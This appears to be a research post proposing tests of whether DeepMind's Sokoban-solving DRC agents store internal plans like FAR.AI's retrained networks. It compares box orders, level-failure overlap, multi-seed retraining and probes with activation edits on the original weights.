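The easiest test is to study any Sokoban footage among DeepMind's videos. A clip shows the whole board, so a researcher could copy the level, give it to the FAR AI network and compare the moves. Four boxes can reach their targets in 24 orders, although on most levels only some work. If the two agents chose the same order on many levels where several orders work, that would be better evidence of a shared method than similar solve rates.

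A difference in order between DeepMind's agents and FAR.AI's would mean little unless the agents FAR.AI trained from different seeds all followed the same order on those levels. No video can show whether an agent stores a plan.

Running the retrained agents on the hard levels would also take little compute, and FAR.AI has done part of this. Its DRC(3,3) solved 42.8% of them, or 49.7% with six thinking steps, and its ResNet solved 26.2%. Comparing which levels each network fails would be more useful. If their successes were unrelated, two networks that each solve 43% of levels would both solve about 18% of them. The real overlap will be larger, because some levels are easier for every network. A fair baseline is the overlap between a ResNet and a DRC of similar strength, which could be a copy of the DRC saved earlier in training.

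If two DRC seeds overlap more than this baseline, DRC networks have strengths and weaknesses of their own. The hard levels, which one DeepMind DRC(3,3) failed ten times, would then show some of those weaknesses. If the seeds don't overlap more, the levels are probably just difficult for networks in general. Neither result would show what the original agents stored in their memory.

A much stronger test would be to train networks from many random seeds on DeepMind's recipe and probe each one. But Guez and colleagues do not give the starting distribution of the weights or say whether they limited the size of gradients. The step penalty and the form of the shortcut to the final layer are also uncertain. Trying two options for each would give four versions of the recipe, and five seeds per version would give 20 networks. DeepMind's published parameter count would help to check the rebuilt architecture.

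Full-length runs may be unnecessary, because signs of planning appeared in both retrained networks within 50 million steps. Twenty runs of that length would total a billion steps and take about 40 days on one workstation at the speed of the Thinker baseline.

If all 20 networks stored plans that responded to edits, it would be hard to argue that DeepMind's agents lacked them. If only some did, their share would be a rough estimate of the probability that each original agent did. Researchers could then check whether the networks without plans benefited from thinking steps. If they did, the benefit that DeepMind's networks got from thinking steps would be weak evidence of a plan, and if they did not, it would be strong evidence.

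Only DeepMind can make the decisive test possible, by releasing the weights or running the probes itself. The computing cost would be small. Bush and colleagues trained their main probes on about 107,000 steps from 3,000 attempts at levels, and tested them on about 26,000 steps from another 1,000. DeepMind should also train the same probes on the raw board, and let some of them read neighbouring squares in case its agents shifted their plans. The results could come out in several ways:

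- If probes read future pushes well from the memory and edits redirect the boxes, the tested agents stored and used box directions. No inference from retrained networks would be needed.
- If probes work but edits fail, the agents held information about future pushes, but they may not have used it in that form.
- If probes do no better on the memory than on the raw board, the agents did not store box directions in the way the retrained networks do. They might still have used a plan in some other form.

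With the weights, researchers could also look for path channels and plan extension kernels, and see how the agents erased a blocked path without a negative output gate. They should test several of DeepMind's networks, because one might not be typical. If the weights no longer exist, the original training code would still help, because researchers could retrain the agents without guessing how DeepMind did it.
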